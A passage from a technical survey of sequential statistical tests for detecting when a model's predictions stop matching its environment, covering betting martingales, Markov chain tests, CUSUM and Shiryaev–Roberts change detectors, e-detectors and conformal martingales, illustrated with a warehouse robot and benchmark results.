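which is outside the model's range of 0.15 to 0.35, but only slightly. The divergence from 0.35 is 0.0077, which gives about 390 steps. This is close to the 380 steps that Kurečka and colleagues report for the best bets with this information. The restricted form of bets based on the Brier score raises that to 650, and learning the right size of bet raises it to 1,200.

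If the agent chooses left and right equally often, the frequency of the less likely neighbour becomes

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25,

exactly what the original model predicts. The score-based monitor is then blind to the wind, however long it runs. The error is just as large as before and is present at every step, but moves to the left have too many slips and moves to the right too few, and the two cancel.

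The coordinate-based monitor belongs to a class that Kurečka and colleagues call mixtures of linear monitors. Here, it gives each possible next cell x the weight

p(x)^θ₁ × exp(θ₂ × position of x),

where p(x) is the midpoint of the model's range, and turns the weights into a bet with RIPr. Because θ₁ and θ₂ are the same in every cell, evidence of wind in one cell improves the bets in all the others. With θ₁ = 1.43 and θ₂ = 0.69, the weights match the true probabilities everywhere except at the two ends of the line.

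Since these values are unknown, the monitor uses an equal mixture of 300 pairs, drawn at random from a normal distribution before it starts. For the exact mixture over a normal distribution with variance σ², the log-wealth after T steps is behind that of any fixed θ by at most

‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + d log(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

where d is the number of parameters and B is the largest absolute value of any feature. Like the universal portfolio's lag, this one grows only logarithmically. At practical error levels the bound is loose. With positions numbered 1 to 13, it allows a lag of about 20 after 350 steps, whereas the observed delay corresponds to only about 3.

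The coordinates work well here because the wind always blows in the same direction. If it blew right in one half of the line and left in the other, no single value of θ₂ could describe it, and the transition-wise monitor might well raise an alarm first.

### The 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested these designs on 23 environments. Eighteen were Markov chains from the PRISM benchmarks, including communication protocols and a model of a die, and the largest had almost 19 million states. Each original chain served as the true environment, and the team corrupted it in nine ways to produce wrong models, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each state or by adding random noise of up to 0.05. The other five environments were windy gridworlds whose models left out the wind. Each model had an exact version and four interval versions, with margins of 5% or 10% of each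 probability, or a fixed 0.05 or 0.1. Counting the uncorrupted chains as models too, this made 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps.

In 148 cases, the true environment was inside the set. The false-alarm rate was below 5% in every one of them, for every monitor.

The team measured detection against a reference monitor called the Oracle, which is given the true probabilities and places the best bets against the set. The Oracle raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. Of these, the mixture of linear monitors, here with features computed only from the model's predictions, missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the transition-wise monitor missed 21.5%. These percentages leave out the runs in which even the Oracle raised no alarm. By the paper's figures, about 22,900 of those omitted runs had an environment outside the set, roughly a tenth of all the runs with a detectable fault.

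The differences in speed were smaller. The mixture was faster than the transition-wise monitor in 20.4% of the runs and slower in 12.0%, and most of the rest were ties. Many of the corruptions were so severe that any sensible bet detected them quickly. The transition-wise monitor did well in small models and in models that kept returning to the same states.

The gridworlds were harder. One has 3,196 states, so a run visits each state about three times on average. Adding coordinates to the mixture nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the fault. It detected the fault in 5.6 times as many runs as the transition-wise monitor did, and missed it in only two runs where the transition-wise monitor caught it. But the experimenters chose the coordinates knowing that the fault was a wind, whereas an operator has to choose features before knowing the fault. The experimenters also drew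 each random corruption only once per chain, so all 300 runs of a case test the same fault.

The choice between RIPr and scaling mattered mainly for the score-based monitor. RIPr made it faster in 77.2% of the runs and slower in 5.0%, although the scaled version made detections in more runs overall. The two constructions performed almost identically for the mixture of linear monitors.

### Tests for Markov chains

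The transition-wise monitor comes from *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025). The paper's null hypothesis is a single known chain P, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The test applies the plug-in method to transitions by betting at each step on transition probabilities estimated from the earlier steps.

The waiting time depends on how well the estimator learns and on the distance between the chains. If Q is the true chain and π(i) is the share of time it spends in state i in the long run, that distance is

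D(Q, P) = sum over states i of π(i) × KL(Q(· | i) ‖ P(· | i)).

An error in a state that the agent rarely visits contributes little to D. Fields and colleagues prove that the expected waiting time is at most of order log(1/(αD))/D if the estimator's log-wealth stays within order log t of the best possible, the ratios Q/P are bounded, and the true chain is ergodic, meaning that it keeps returning to all its states without a fixed period. They compared their test with a fixed-length test on a random chain with five states. The fixed-length test needed well over 10,000 observations to detect the hardest faults reliably, and it had to use that many whatever the actual fault was. The sequential test stopped much sooner when the fault was easy to detect.

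Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extend the theory to sets of chains. Unlike in an interval MDP, the environment has to use one fixed chain from the set throughout. For every valid test that is certain to detect Q eventually, they prove that

expected waiting time ≥ log(1/α)/D* − 2C/π_min,

where D* is the smallest D(Q, P) for any P in the set, π_min is the long-run share of the least visited state, and C is a constant that depends on Q and tends to be large if the chain takes long to forget where it started. The first term has the same form as the bound for independent data. The second allows for runs that start or end in unusually informative states.

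In the line world, D* is 0.024 and the first term is 124 steps, but the second term is in the thousands, so the bound is useless at α = 0.05. The paper also gives a sharper version that uses the exact correction for the start and end of the run. This correction is only about one step in the line world, because the agent picks each action independently of its position. No valid test can therefore average fewer than about 123 steps there, and the best betting monitor, at 130 steps, has little room for improvement.

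Sethi and colleagues also construct a test whose waiting time matches the first term as α goes to zero. It compares the observed transition frequencies with the closest chain in the set and raises an alarm when the total divergence passes a threshold that rises with the number of visits to each state. With five states and 100 visits to each, the threshold is about 88, whereas a bettor who knew the true chain would need only log 20 = 3.0. In one of their five-state examples, the estimated false-alarm probability was around 10⁻³⁰, against an allowed 5%.

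The wait grows with the size of the chain. In another simulation at α = 0.05, it averaged 666 steps with 32 states, 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128. Each doubling of the states roughly quadrupled both the wait and the number of transition probabilities. When Kurečka and colleagues ran this test on their gridworlds, it detected no faults within 10,000 steps. Optimality as α goes to zero is a poor guide to performance at α = 0.05, where the test spends most of the wait learning the alternative.

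The test can handle sets that intervals cannot describe. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that transition probabilities are linear in some known features. Sethi and colleagues tested this assumption on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They divided the car's position and speed into 64 states and had it act at random. For each of three feature sets, evidence against linearity grew steadily and the test rejected linearity.

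An agent's policy can also include such a test. A set of possible environments is *non-rectangular* if the transition probabilities in different states depend on one another, as in the warehouse that is dry or damp throughout. For such sets, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) constructs a policy that continually tests its assumed transition probabilities against a mixture of alternatives. At error level ρ, the expected time to reject a wrong assumption grows with log(1/ρ) instead of 1/ρ, which the paper describes as important for the policy's design.

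### The price of a wider set

A wider set of possible environments makes every fault outside it harder to detect. The table shows this for the line world with the same wind and the same agent, assuming the monitor knows the wind and places the best fair bet.

| Range for the intended move | Growth rate | Steps at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 exactly | 0.099 | 30 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.054 | 55 |
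| 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.024 | 124 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.0063 | 475 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 0 | never |

The wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly as the edge of the range approaches the true success rate. If the gripper's true success rate is 0.92, just outside the range of 0.93 to 0.97, the wait rises from about 370 attempts with a single model to about 4,070 with the range.

Ignoring errors inside the ranges is acceptable if the agent plans for the whole set of models. An engineer can compute a policy that meets its specification under every model in the set, so the guarantee still holds when these errors occur. If the set is wide, such a policy will be more cautious than it needs to be in most of the environments. If the agent instead plans with the midpoint of each range, its plan can fail without the monitor raising an alarm.

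### From finite states to learned world models

Many newer agents use a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the environment will do next. Kurečka and colleagues see potential for monitoring the discrete parts of such models, such as the one in the reinforcement-learning agent Dreamer, but their experiments don't include a world model.

The false-alarm guarantee would carry over easily to a world model. It requires a finite number of possible outcomes and a set of forecasts before each outcome, but no repeated states and no Markov property. The time per step depends on how many outcomes are possible next, not on the total number of states. With up to 125 possible outcomes, the slowest monitor took 6.5 milliseconds per step. A world model with many discrete variables has far more than 125 possible combinations of values, so the monitor would probably have to bet on the variables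 one at a time.

Finding a suitable set is harder. Counting transitions gives no useful ranges if the agent never sees the same state twice. An engineer could use the mixtures of several networks' forecasts, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and the true distribution may then lie outside them. The test would still be valid for the set, but it would eventually raise an alarm over a trivial error, as it did with the single model.

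The discrete variables also come from the agent's own encoder, the part of the network that summarises raw observations. If the encoder gives wet and dry boxes the same code, a monitor that receives only the codes cannot bet on the difference.

The theory for Markov chains assumes that the monitor sees the full state and that the number of states is finite. Sethi and colleagues list infinite state spaces and hidden states as open problems. Fields and colleagues suggest replacing their estimator with a recurrent neural network, which could learn dependencies of any form. The false-alarm bound would still hold if the null hypothesis specified a probability for each next observation, but the bound on the waiting time would need a new proof.

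## Detecting a change after a long run of good predictions

Suppose the warehouse robot matches its model for its first 1,000 attempts. Then its rubber pads wear out, and its success rate drops from 0.95 to 0.85. A test martingale that has bet on 0.85 since the first attempt will still raise an alarm eventually, but by the time of the change it has lost almost all its wealth.

### Why a single test martingale reacts late

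While the model is right, the monitor's log-wealth falls by about 0.051 per attempt. After 1,000 attempts it is about −51. Once the pads wear out, log-wealth rises by 0.070 per attempt, and it has to regain the 51 before it can climb to log 20 = 3.0. The alarm therefore takes

(50.7 + 3.0) / 0.0703 ≈ 765 attempts,

compared with 43 if the fault had been there from the start. Each further good attempt adds another 0.72 attempts to the delay. After a million good attempts, the delay would be about 722,000.

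A monitor that learns its bets loses less in the good period, because it soon bets on nearly the same rate as the model. The universal portfolio would typically need about 310 attempts to detect a change after 1,000 good ones. But it still bets on a single failure rate for the whole record, so the good attempts dilute the bad ones. After a million good attempts, it would need almost 10,000 to detect the change.

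### Restarting the bet

CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents these losses from building up. Whenever wealth has fallen below 1, the monitor discards it and starts again with 1. If L is the factor that the bet pays at the current attempt, the rule is

new value = L × max(old value, 1).

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, starts an additional bet of 1 at every attempt and adds up the wealth of all of them:

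new value = L × (old value + 1).

Both values start at 0. CUSUM is the highest current wealth from any one starting time, and Shiryaev–Roberts is the total current wealth from all starting times. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) presents CUSUM in logarithms, as a random walk that is set to zero whenever it would become negative. The same process describes how long a new job waits in a queue.

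Here are ten attempts with the bet on 0.85, which pays 0.895 after a success and 3 after a drop.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Single bet | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.16 | 4.62 | 4.13 | 12.4 |
| CUSUM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 8.05 | 7.21 | 6.45 | 19.3 |
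| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.89 | 1.70 | 2.41 | 3.05 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 100 |

With four successes at the start, CUSUM and the single bet differ only slightly. After 1,000 successes in a row, the single bet would be at about 10⁻⁴⁸, CUSUM would still be at 0.89, and Shiryaev–Roberts would have levelled off at 8.5.

These detectors need a higher alarm threshold than 20 because they have many chances to cross it. With a threshold of 1,000, the CUSUM delay is about 6.91/0.0703, or 98 attempts, however long the good period was. This estimate ignores overshoot and the way resets after the change shorten the delay. A fuller calculation gives about 91 attempts.

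### E-detectors and the average run length

Restarting makes an eventual false alarm certain. If the model is right, CUSUM repeatedly returns to its starting value, and each time it has the same small chance of reaching the threshold before the next reset. Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the monitor tops up its betting wealth when it restarts. The usual guarantee is instead a lower bound on the average run length (ARL), the expected number of steps to a false alarm when nothing has changed.

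Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, derive this guarantee from one property. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M such that, when nothing has changed,

expected value of M at τ ≤ expected value of τ

for every stopping time τ. An e-process has a fixed budget of 1, whereas an e-detector's budget grows by 1 at each step.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector because its expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ. The statistic is the total wealth of a series of bets, one started at each step. Each bet is fair and starts with 1, so its expected wealth at any later stopping time is at most 1, and the monitor has started τ bets by time τ. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it is an e-detector too.

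To prove the ARL bound, let T be the first time that M reaches a threshold b. If T has a positive probability of being infinite, its expected value is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M is at least b at time T, so

b ≤ expected value of M at T ≤ expected value of T.

A threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. The proof does not assume independent observations.

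The actual ARL can be much higher. For the robot's bet at this threshold, it is about 1,460 with Shiryaev–Roberts and about 30,000 with CUSUM. The Shiryaev–Roberts excess comes only from overshoot. At 3,000 parcels a day, the CUSUM monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten days. An operator who can accept an ARL of 1,000 could lower the CUSUM threshold to about 36, which would cut the delay to about 51 attempts.

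Such tuning requires the exact distribution of the observations before the change. A monitor that tests one exact forecast has that distribution and can find the threshold by simulation. If the null hypothesis allows many distributions, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with the guaranteed threshold, because it never reacts later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

### False alarms at the start

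A large ARL does not rule out frequent early false alarms, because it is only an average. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule with an ARL of 4 that raises its false alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7.

E-detectors exclude such behaviour. Take an e-detector with threshold b and a fixed time t, and stop at T or t, whichever comes first. If the alarm comes by time t, the stopped value is at least b. Hence

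b × P(T ≤ t) ≤ expected stopped value ≤ t,

and the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most t/b. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 50 attempts is at most 5%.

The same argument works when the horizon is a stopping time σ, with the expected value of σ in place of t. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this inequality for every σ is the threshold rule of some e-detector. E-detectors are therefore universal for such rules, but not for rules that control only the ARL, as the rule with an ARL of 4 shows. To cover those rules, he defines "weak" e-detectors, which need to satisfy the inequality only when they cross a threshold. However, the average of two weak e-detectors may not be a weak e-detector, so they are of little use for building monitors.

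Giving up the bound on early false alarms can speed up some detections. In one of his examples, the goal is to detect a rise of one standard deviation in normal data, with an ARL of 100. A rule with a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation has a 39% chance of detecting a change already present then, while no e-detector with threshold 100 can exceed 9%. But to keep its ARL at 100, the rule has to be stricter afterwards, so its worst-case average delay is 11.5 steps instead of 10.8.

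### Three limits on false alarms and the delay each permits

An operator can constrain the ARL, the probability of a false alarm by a fixed time, or the probability of a false alarm at any time in the stream. The table compares the robot's detection delays under these three constraints, ignoring overshoot.

| Limit on false alarms | Monitor | Delay after 1,000 good attempts | Delay after 1,000,000 |
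|---|---|---|---|
| ARL at least 1,000 | CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | 98 | 98 |
| At most 5% in the first 10,000 attempts | CUSUM, threshold 200,000 | 174 | – |
| At most 5% ever | Restarted bets with shrinking stakes | 207 | 324 |
| At most 5% ever | Single bet from the start | 765 | 722,000 |

The threshold of 200,000 comes from the bound t/b, but a lower threshold suffices if the distribution before the change is known. Baron and Malov compute the expected exponential of the CUSUM process exactly and show that it grows linearly with time for log-likelihood ratios. They then use Doob's maximal inequality to derive a threshold from this expected value. For the robot, their method gives a threshold of just under 10,000, which reduces the delay from 174 attempts to about 131.

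To limit false alarms over the whole stream, the monitor can still start a new bet at every attempt, but the stakes must add up to at most 1. The total value of the bets is then an e-process, and the threshold can stay at 20. In the table, the bet that starts at attempt s has a stake proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²), a choice from Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. The bet that starts at attempt 1,001 has a stake of about one hundred-thousandth, so it has to grow by a factor of about two million to reach the threshold on its own.

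The delay now grows with the logarithm of the length of the good period. For the robot, lengthening that period from a thousand attempts to a million adds only 117 attempts to the delay. A 5% limit over the whole stream therefore seems reasonable if each false alarm stops a warehouse, while an ARL limit suits an alarm that only prompts a brief inspection.

### The shortest possible delay

A detector's delay depends on when the change comes and what the monitor has seen before it. Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion takes the worst case of both. For a change at step ν, it uses the expected value of T − ν + 1 (or zero if the alarm came before ν), given the history up to step ν − 1. The Lorden delay is the largest such value over all ν and all histories. Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion also takes the worst ν, but it averages over the histories in which no alarm sounded before the change, so it is never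 larger.

For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves its value at 1 or less, so that the bet starts afresh at the change. Shin and colleagues use this to bound the Lorden delay for independent observations after the change by

log b / g + V / g² + 1,

where g is the growth rate after the change and V is the variance of a single change in log-wealth. For the robot and a threshold of 1,000, the bound is 137 attempts.

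George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no rule with at least the same ARL has a smaller Lorden delay. For the robot, no rule with an ARL of 30,000 can improve on CUSUM's worst-case average delay of about 91 attempts. Other rules, such as Shiryaev–Roberts, can still be faster on average for particular change times.

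For a set of possible distributions before the change, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound for large ARLs. As the required ARL γ grows, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

log γ / (smallest KL divergence from the distribution after the change to any in the set).

Their bound holds for Pollak's criterion, and so also for Lorden's. To prove it, they divide time into blocks slightly shorter than this delay. If the ARL is at least γ, some block has a very small chance of a false alarm, at most its length divided by γ. If the change comes at the start of that block, an alarm within it can become likely only if the likelihood ratio grows to nearly γ, and the block is too short for that.

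The paper also constructs a detector that attains the bound for bounded observations whose mean rises above a known limit. The bound applies only in the limit of very large γ. At γ = 30,000, the formula gives 147 attempts for the robot, many more than CUSUM needs.

### Unknown distributions before and after the change

An operator rarely knows how bad the grip will become, so the monitor can run one e-detector for each suspected success rate and average their values. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, but taking the largest value is not generally valid. Shin and colleagues show how to choose the rates and weights so that the delay stays close to that of the best single detector, and how to add new detectors slowly as data accumulate.

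In one simulation, a success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the target ARL was 500. CUSUM, given the new rate, had a worst average delay of 91.3 steps. A detector that repeatedly estimated the new rate by maximum likelihood had a delay of 123.7 steps, even though its threshold was tuned by simulation. The averaged Shiryaev–Roberts detector was given only a range for the new rate, 0.51 to 0.99, and used the guaranteed threshold of 500. It still performed well, and it detected changes near step 500 faster than CUSUM did.

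The researchers also monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis before the change allowed any distribution with an average margin of −1 or lower, and this average could vary from game to game. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, about twelve seasons, the Shiryaev–Roberts version detected an improvement in March 2015, during the season LeBron James returned to the team. CUSUM with the same threshold did not detect it until February 2016.

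E-detectors allow for uncertainty about the distribution before the change by requiring each factor to be fair for every distribution in the null hypothesis. For the robot with a success rate between 0.93 and 0.97, the monitor bets at the odds for 0.93, as before. If the success rate drops to 0.85, a restarted bet on 0.85 takes about 182 attempts to reach 1,000.

Sometimes the operator cannot say which rates are acceptable and only wants to know whether the rate has changed. A rate of 0.85 is then compatible with the null hypothesis if it has been 0.85 from the start. Saha and Ramdas call this the non-partitioned problem, because no boundary separates the distributions before the change from those after it. Their monitor runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector against every candidate constant rate and takes the smallest value as its statistic. If the rate never changes, this statistic cannot exceed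 the value of the detector for the true rate, so the ARL bound still holds.

An alarm after a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 needs strong evidence against every candidate. The attempts after the change provide evidence against 0.95, and the good period provides evidence against 0.85, at a rate of at most 0.051 per attempt. A good period of 1,000 attempts provides more than enough, but 100 attempts provide a log-wealth of only about 5, and a threshold of 1,000 requires 6.9. Saha and Ramdas prove that, for changes that come late enough, the delay is close to log b divided by the KL divergence between the two actual distributions, as if both had been known. They also give a version for changes in the transition probabilities of a two-state Markov chain.

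If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the expected delay in this problem is infinite. A robot with a success rate of 0.85 from the start has not changed, so the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. If the rate instead drops from 0.95 to 0.85 after finitely many attempts, the monitor still has some chance of never raising an alarm, because any finite record possible at 0.85 is also possible at 0.95. Saha and Ramdas therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of on average.

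### Which changes can be detected at all

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) determines when a change can be detected in independent observations. The alarm rule must have an average run length (ARL) of at least γ and a false-alarm probability of at most n/γ by step n, for every n. A change counts as detectable if the Lorden delay grows more slowly than γ.

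The condition requires a countable list of events, each depending on a fixed number of observations. For every possible distribution after the change, at least one event on the list must be more likely than under any distribution allowed before the change. A test of power one exists under exactly the same condition. For the worn gripper, a single event is enough, since the probability of a drop rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Whenever the condition holds, the delay can be of order log γ, so no detectable change requires a delay of higher order.

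Bounding early false alarms can make an otherwise detectable change undetectable. Ramdas constructs a case in which no valid bet can grow after the change, yet a rule that controls only the ARL has a Lorden delay of at most two steps.

A change can also be undetectable because the monitor does not record the relevant information. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the success rate for boxes falls from 90% to 50% and the rate for bags rises from 50% to 90%. The overall rate stays at 70%, and the sequence of successes and failures has the same distribution as before. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves that, for independent observations, if a change does not alter the distribution of a summary, a 5% test that uses only that summary detects the change with probability at most 5%.

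### A gradual slide

Rubber pads wear out gradually. Suppose the success rate falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.85 over 1,000 attempts, and the monitor is the CUSUM with a bet on 0.85 and a threshold of 1,000. This bet gains on average only when the failure rate is above 9.2%, which happens after attempt 419. The growth rate then rises from zero, and log-wealth takes another 338 attempts to reach 6.9, the natural log of the threshold. The alarm therefore comes near attempt 757, compared with attempt 98 after a sudden drop.

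That calculation uses the average growth and ignores chance runs of drops, which usually trigger the alarm earlier. Their effect is large on slower slides. The following table gives the average time to an alarm for the same CUSUM monitor at constant failure rates.

| Failure rate | Average attempts to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30,000 |
| 6% | 7,200 |
| 8% | 950 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 91 |

If the slide takes 10,000 attempts, average growth alone would put the alarm at about attempt 5,300, but the alarm rates in the table put it at around attempt 2,600, when the failure rate is about 7.6%. If the slide takes 100,000 attempts, the alarm comes at around attempt 10,000, when the failure rate is about 6%. But an unchanged robot would have about a 28% chance of a false alarm by then, so this alarm is much weaker evidence of a fault.

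A bet on a milder fault reacts earlier in the slide. With a bet on 0.92, wealth grows on average once the failure rate passes 6.4%, about a seventh of the way through. Averaging the detectors for 0.92 and 0.85 covers both slow wear and sudden damage, and the resulting log-wealth is at most log 2 below that of the better detector.

### When the model adapts

A model that keeps learning can track a gradual decline in performance so closely that its forecasts are never far wrong. Suppose the robot's model uses the average failure rate over the last 1,000 attempts as its forecast, and the true rate rises steadily from 5% to 15% over 10,000 attempts. The forecast lags the true rate by about 500 attempts, so it is too low by only about half a percentage point.

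Suppose also that the monitor knows the size of this lag and adds half a percentage point to every forecast before it bets. Its expected log-wealth from exploiting the lag is then only about 1.5 over the whole slide. That is half of what a threshold of 20 requires and less than a quarter of what 1,000 requires, so an alarm is unlikely even though the robot drops three times as many parcels by the end as it did at the start.

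Song's theorem covers a similar situation, but for a fixed summary of each observation. Here the forecast changes with the data, so the errors keep nearly the same pattern. Each forecast is still almost correct when the model issues it, so the monitor has not malfunctioned.

To detect the slide, the operator can run a second monitor on a frozen copy of the original model, much as Xu monitored both a retrained mortgage model and one frozen in 2015. If the CUSUM bets on a success rate of 0.85 against the original forecast of 0.95, this monitor raises an alarm at around attempt 2,600, however well the current model has adapted. If the robot's plans need a success rate of at least 0.90, the operator can test that requirement directly by betting at the odds for 0.90.

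## Tests that assume exchangeable data, and why they fire on dependent data

The detectors in the previous section bet at odds that come from the model's forecast or from a set of success rates the operator accepts. Many deployed models predict a single number without probabilities, so they provide no such odds. An operator can still check whether the forecast errors look different from earlier ones. The standard tool is the conformal test martingale, which Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced in 2003. Its null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from any one distribution are exchangeable, but a series with a trend, a daily cycle or a sudden change is not.

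### Betting on ranks

Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts how many seconds each grip will take. After each grip, the monitor computes a score, here the absolute error of the prediction. It then ranks the new score among all n scores so far, including the new one, and turns the rank into a p-value:

p = (number of larger scores + u × number of scores equal to the new one) / n.

The new score counts as equal to itself, and u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

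The monitor bets against that uniformity with a probability density, as in the tests on PITs. For example, betting with the density ½p^(−½) increases the monitor's wealth when p is small, which happens often when the errors are growing.

| Grip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (seconds) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| p-value | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
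| Factor | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 2.24 |
| Wealth | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

An alarm threshold of 20 again keeps the false-alarm probability at 5% or less, and nobody has to know how the errors are distributed.

The monitor is sensitive only to the order of the data, as is PITMonitor, a test of this kind that uses PITs as the scores. A model that has underestimated every grip by three seconds since its first day can therefore pass.

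### Why the operator should watch only the ranks

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove in *Testing exchangeability* (2021) that a test supermartingale on the raw data is useless for this null hypothesis. A record of successes and failures is exchangeable at any constant success rate, so each bet has to be fair at every rate from 0 to 1. At rates close to 1, nearly every attempt succeeds, so a success can multiply wealth by at most 1. The same holds for a failure at rates close to 0, so wealth can never rise.

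The conformal martingale avoids this by discarding information, so it is a martingale only for someone who sees just the p-values. Suppose grip errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 second, and the operator knows this. After a first error of 0.1 seconds, the operator knows that the second will probably be larger, so the second p-value will probably be below ½. If the operator stops after one grip when its error is above half a second, and otherwise after two, the expected wealth with the bet in the table is 1.10, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

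The alarm at 20 remains valid when the operator can see the raw log, because seeing it does not change the probability that wealth ever reaches 20. But an operator who halts the robot because of something in the raw log cannot treat the wealth at that moment as an e-value. Using the raw log to choose the next bet is also invalid.

Ramdas and colleagues construct an e-process that remains valid when the operator sees everything. For success-or-failure data, it bets against every constant success rate, and its value is the lowest resulting wealth, much like the monitor for the warehouse that is either dry or damp. Its bets come from a mixture of Markov chains, so it has power one against records in which each outcome depends on the one before. They applied it to 4,404 days of rain records for North London, and it firmly rejected exchangeability. A tendency for wet days to follow wet days is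 enough to cause this, even if the climate does not change.

### A large change that the ranks do not show

The data can also change without disturbing the ranks. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulates pairs (x, y) with variance 1 and correlation ½, where the best prediction of y is x/2. The score is the probability density of y given x. Wealth passed 10²⁵⁵ when the averages jumped from (0, 0) to (2, 2) after 10,000 observations, but it kept falling when they jumped to (20, 10) instead. The second jump kept the averages on the line y = x/2, so the p-values stayed uniform and no bet on them could have gained.

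If the parcels became far heavier and grip times rose exactly as the model predicts, the predictions would be as good as before, and an operator who cares only about them would be no worse off. To detect the change in the parcels, the operator would need a different score, such as the distance of each observation from the old average.

### Tolerating a change in the inputs

More often, the test has the opposite problem and fires on a harmless change, such as when the robot starts to pick boxes four times out of five instead of half the time. This is a covariate shift, which changes the inputs but not the relation between input and outcome. A change in that relation is called a concept shift.

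*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) handles covariate shift by weighting each earlier score by its input's current frequency divided by its earlier frequency. For the robot, box errors get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and bag errors 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If a new error is larger than all the earlier box errors and smaller than all the earlier bag errors, its ordinary p-value is about 0.5. Its weighted p-value is about 0.2, which is how often errors that large now occur.

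WATCH estimates these weights with a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones. A second conformal martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when this adaptation starts. When the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a concept shift if the input martingale has stayed low, or a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct if the input martingale has also risen.

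Prinster and colleagues induced mild covariate shifts in three tabular datasets, on medical spending, superconductors and bicycle hire. The models' 90% prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes, so no alarm was necessary. On average over 200 runs, the standard martingale crossed its alarm threshold on all three datasets, while WATCH did not cross its threshold on any of them. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms but missed slightly more of the changes that mattered.

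For concept shifts, the team compared both martingales with a sequential test that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss. All three had a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 176 steps | 174 steps | 887 steps |
| Bicycle hire | 183 steps | 183 steps | 687 steps |
| Medical spending | 121 steps | 121 steps | 480 steps |

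The speed therefore comes from betting on ranks, and the weights add tolerance without slowing the test. But the false-alarm bound now depends on the estimated weights being correct, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them poorly.

### Delay after a long good period

A conformal martingale that starts at the first observation loses wealth for as long as nothing changes, as does the single bet on a failure rate of 15%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which log-wealth falls by about 0.041 per observation before the change. After the change, no single observation can raise it by more than 0.459, so even with the luckiest possible ranks, recovery takes about 9% as many observations as came before the change. An average observation regains at most 0.041, so the actual delay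 is at least about as long as the period before the change.

The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions of the test restart the wealth, but this does not always help if the monitor mixes several bets. Suppose it holds one bet on high ranks and a milder one on low ranks. The milder bet loses only 0.010 per observation during the good period, so it eventually holds nearly all the remaining wealth. The existing procedures keep these shares when they restart, so if the ranks then rise, almost all the wealth is bet on low ranks. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that with an average run length of γ, the detection delay can be of order √γ, when order log γ should be possible.

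Their own procedure starts a fresh mixture at every observation, with the original shares. As in the previous section, shrinking stakes limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and equal stakes give an e-detector. The procedure also learns its score from the data. For a change after T observations, the delay under the stricter limit is about

log T / KL(distribution after ‖ distribution before),

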